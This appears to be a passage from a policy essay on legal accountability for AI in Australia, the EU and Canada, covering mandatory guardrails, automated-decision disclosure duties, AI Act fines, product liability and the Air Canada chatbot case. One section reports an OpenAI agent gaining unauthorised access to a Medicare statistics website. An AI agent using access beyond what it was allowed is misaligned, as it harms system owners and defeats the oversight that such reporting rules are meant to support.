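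Clarke's fear exposes a weakness in this argument. A company that had complied only nominally with the guidance could still cite it in its defence, and vague guidance makes nominal compliance easier. Guidance also influences the standard of care only if somebody sues, and few people can afford to.

### Australia's mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian Government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for developers and deployers of high-risk AI, which would have made both halves of Principle 8 compulsory. One guardrail would have required organisations to set up and publish an accountability process, and another to enable human control or intervention. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the guardrails as focused on testing, transparency and accountability. The proposal also included ways to enforce them through existing legal frameworks, according to Gradient Institute's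 *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*. The Minister for Industry and Science (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment, until 4 October.

The government then changed its mind. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises it on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* explains that the commission preferred existing laws that apply to any technology, to avoid discouraging innovation. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 took the same approach. One of its chapters, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, leaves each regulator to deal with AI in its own field and creates an AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise the regulators. The department also promises that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation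 is needed.

Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this a "major reversal". Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, described the government both as dumping the guardrails and as pausing work on them, but companies had no new duties in either case.

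Relying on existing law is reasonable where that law already covers the harm. A Treasury review found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for other goods and services. But a right is of limited use to someone who can't find out what happened. The department acknowledges that businesses are often unsure who would be liable when they adopt AI, and proposes to clarify how current laws apply. *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, from the automated decision-making research centre ADM+S, objects that the government identified years ago that these laws were difficult to apply and has not resolved the difficulties.

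### The Medicare breach and the plans of 2026

The government moved back towards legislation in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced national standards for AI that they expected to put into law early in 2027. Most of the detail concerned electricity and water for data centres and the protection of artists' work. Rowland, Wells and colleagues came closer to Principle 8 in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which promised a legal duty on AI companies to design for safety and a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The framework could address some of what went wrong in Robodebt, but it was still only a promise three years after the royal commission reported.

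A security incident then led to more specific proposals. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a website holding statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this three months later in an email to a generic public inbox, according to So (2026) in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the effect on government systems was minor but the delay was "completely unacceptable", as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

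On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour by their systems, and another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The prime minister also announced legislation that would create an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Companies that develop the most advanced models would have to:

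- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government promptly about incidents
- let independent assessors evaluate their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- keep up with changes in the rules as the technology develops

In the Medicare case it was easy to identify the responsible company, but the government could not question OpenAI about an incident it didn't know about. A duty to report would fix that, and a regulator with penalties would be a forum in the full sense. However, the plan is much narrower than the 2024 guardrails. It targets a few developers, so it would not cover a bank that uses a credit-scoring tool or the small vendor that built it. None of the six duties requires a company to name a responsible person.

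### The duty to disclose automated decisions

A law that does cover the bank takes effect on 10 December 2026. Parliament added it to the Privacy Act in 2024, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, enforces it. The Act applies to federal agencies, to organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million and to some others. As OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) explains, the new duty applies if three things are true:

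- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation must then state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information such programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they help people make. Because this duty covers programs that guide or recommend a decision, a bank probably can't avoid it by having an officer confirm each refusal. The duty also covers simple programs that follow fixed rules, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt.

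The electrician from the earlier example could therefore read in the bank's privacy policy that a program uses transaction records to help decide loan applications. The policy would not need to state that the program had recommended this refusal, or why, or who was accountable for it. The OAIC says the duty gives people no right to contest a decision or request information, and does not require anyone to notify them. In Western Australia, by contrast, organisations covered by the state's privacy law have had to notify people of significant automated decisions since July 2026, explain on request how the system works, and let them ask for a human to intervene.

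Disclosure can still help people use other laws. Someone who knows that a program helped reject their job application has a better idea of what to ask in a discrimination complaint.

How much organisations disclose will depend on enforcement. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Freedom of information law already required them to publish operational information about how they make decisions, but only 17% disclosed automated decision-making in it. Another 9% were probably using it without saying so. The OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% had automated any decisions, and some may not have. The OAIC has since begun amending its guidelines to make clear that agencies must publish this information, so some agencies may not have realised they had to.

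The regulator, OAIC, has prepared for the new duty by publishing *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). On 3 December OAIC (2026) announced that it had used new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices for the first time. This suggests it is willing to act on breaches of privacy law without waiting for a long court case.

### What penalties add in the EU

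The EU's AI Act backs its duties with fines. A company that uses AI for a banned purpose, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking most other rules, including those for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, is €15 million or 3%. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for failing to assign competent people to oversee its scoring tool.

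No authority can impose that fine yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and legislators adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, the date is August 2028. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. Defenders of soft rules can fairly object that legislators set dates for duties before anyone had worked out how to meet them. But companies have continued to prepare for those dates, which they might not do for a voluntary code.

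Fines also go to public authorities, so a wrongly refused borrower would receive none of the €60 million and would have to bring a separate claim for compensation.

### Who pays when nobody is at fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides one route to compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The liability is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to prove fault.

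Suppose a robot lawnmower fails to recognise a child in long grass and injures the child's hand. In a negligence claim, the parents would have to identify something the manufacturer should reasonably have done but didn't, and they would probably lose if it had tested the mower thoroughly. Under the directive, they have to prove that the mower was defective, that the child was injured and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and people are entitled to expect that a mower will not cut a child. The manufacturer then has to pay, even if all its engineers worked carefully.

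If another company supplied the faulty image-recognition software, the parents can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can argue later about how to share it. If the manufacturer disobeys a court order to disclose evidence, the court will presume the mower was defective. These rules remove much of the advantage companies get from complicated supply chains and trade secrets.

The manufacturer can still escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law has removed this defence. For a system that learns in unpredictable ways, the defence could bring back part of the gap that Matthias described, this time as a gap in compensation. But the defence is narrow, because the manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is much harder than showing that it could not have done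 so itself.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not help the electrician. The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of purely financial loss or discrimination must rely on national laws, which differ between member states.

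### Blaming the chatbot or the user

Courts can sometimes hold an organisation responsible for what its AI system produces without new legislation. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. This was wrong. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund.

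In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

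In November 2025, a Munich court rejected OpenAI's argument that users who asked ChatGPT for song lyrics had produced the output and should answer for it. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs when asked. The court held OpenAI responsible because simple requests were enough to bring out the lyrics, and because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models that memorised them. The ruling was open to appeal and dealt only with copyright. A court might decide differently if a user had worked hard to get around a system's safeguards, since that user would have contributed more to the result.

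In both cases the judges looked for whoever controlled the system and made it available to the public. This is also Himmelreich's answer to Sparrow, and the judges reached it without any theory of machine autonomy. Neither decision binds Australian courts, and the tribunal's does not bind other courts in Canada.

### What law leaves undone

Moffatt won without learning who at Air Canada had approved the chatbot, whether anyone had tested its answers on fares, or who could have corrected it. The airline didn't even tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The tribunal needed none of this information to decide who should pay. Strict liability requires even less inquiry, because a claimant who doesn't have to prove fault has no reason to find out who was at fault. If a company settles, as Uber did after Elaine Herzberg's death, a court may never examine these questions.

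This often helps the injured person, since the money arrives sooner, but it does little to prevent the next harm unless the cost makes the company investigate itself. A large company may find it cheaper to pay a few claims, or let its insurer pay them, than to redesign a system. The Florida jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla to change that calculation, but courts allow such damages only for serious misconduct.

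Small harms rarely reach a court. If an airline's chatbot misquotes a fee and costs each of 100,000 customers $40, the airline gains $4 million, but no customer has much reason to spend a day claiming $40, and many never notice the mistake. Moffatt's case was unusual because he had kept a screenshot and persisted over a few hundred dollars. Class actions and regulators can combine small claims, as the Robodebt settlement did, but only after someone has noticed the pattern. Wrongful refusals are even harder to challenge, because an applicant who doesn't get a loan usually can't tell whether the decision was wrong.

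Legislators could address part of this problem by requiring organisations to identify the people responsible, as Australia's finance regime does for senior executives. A similar law for high-risk AI could require a deployer to record who approved each system, who can stop it and who reviews complaints, and to give those names to a regulator on request. This would add little work for a careful organisation, because the National AI Centre already recommends keeping most of these records. The regulator would still need enough staff to request the records before a scandal occurs.
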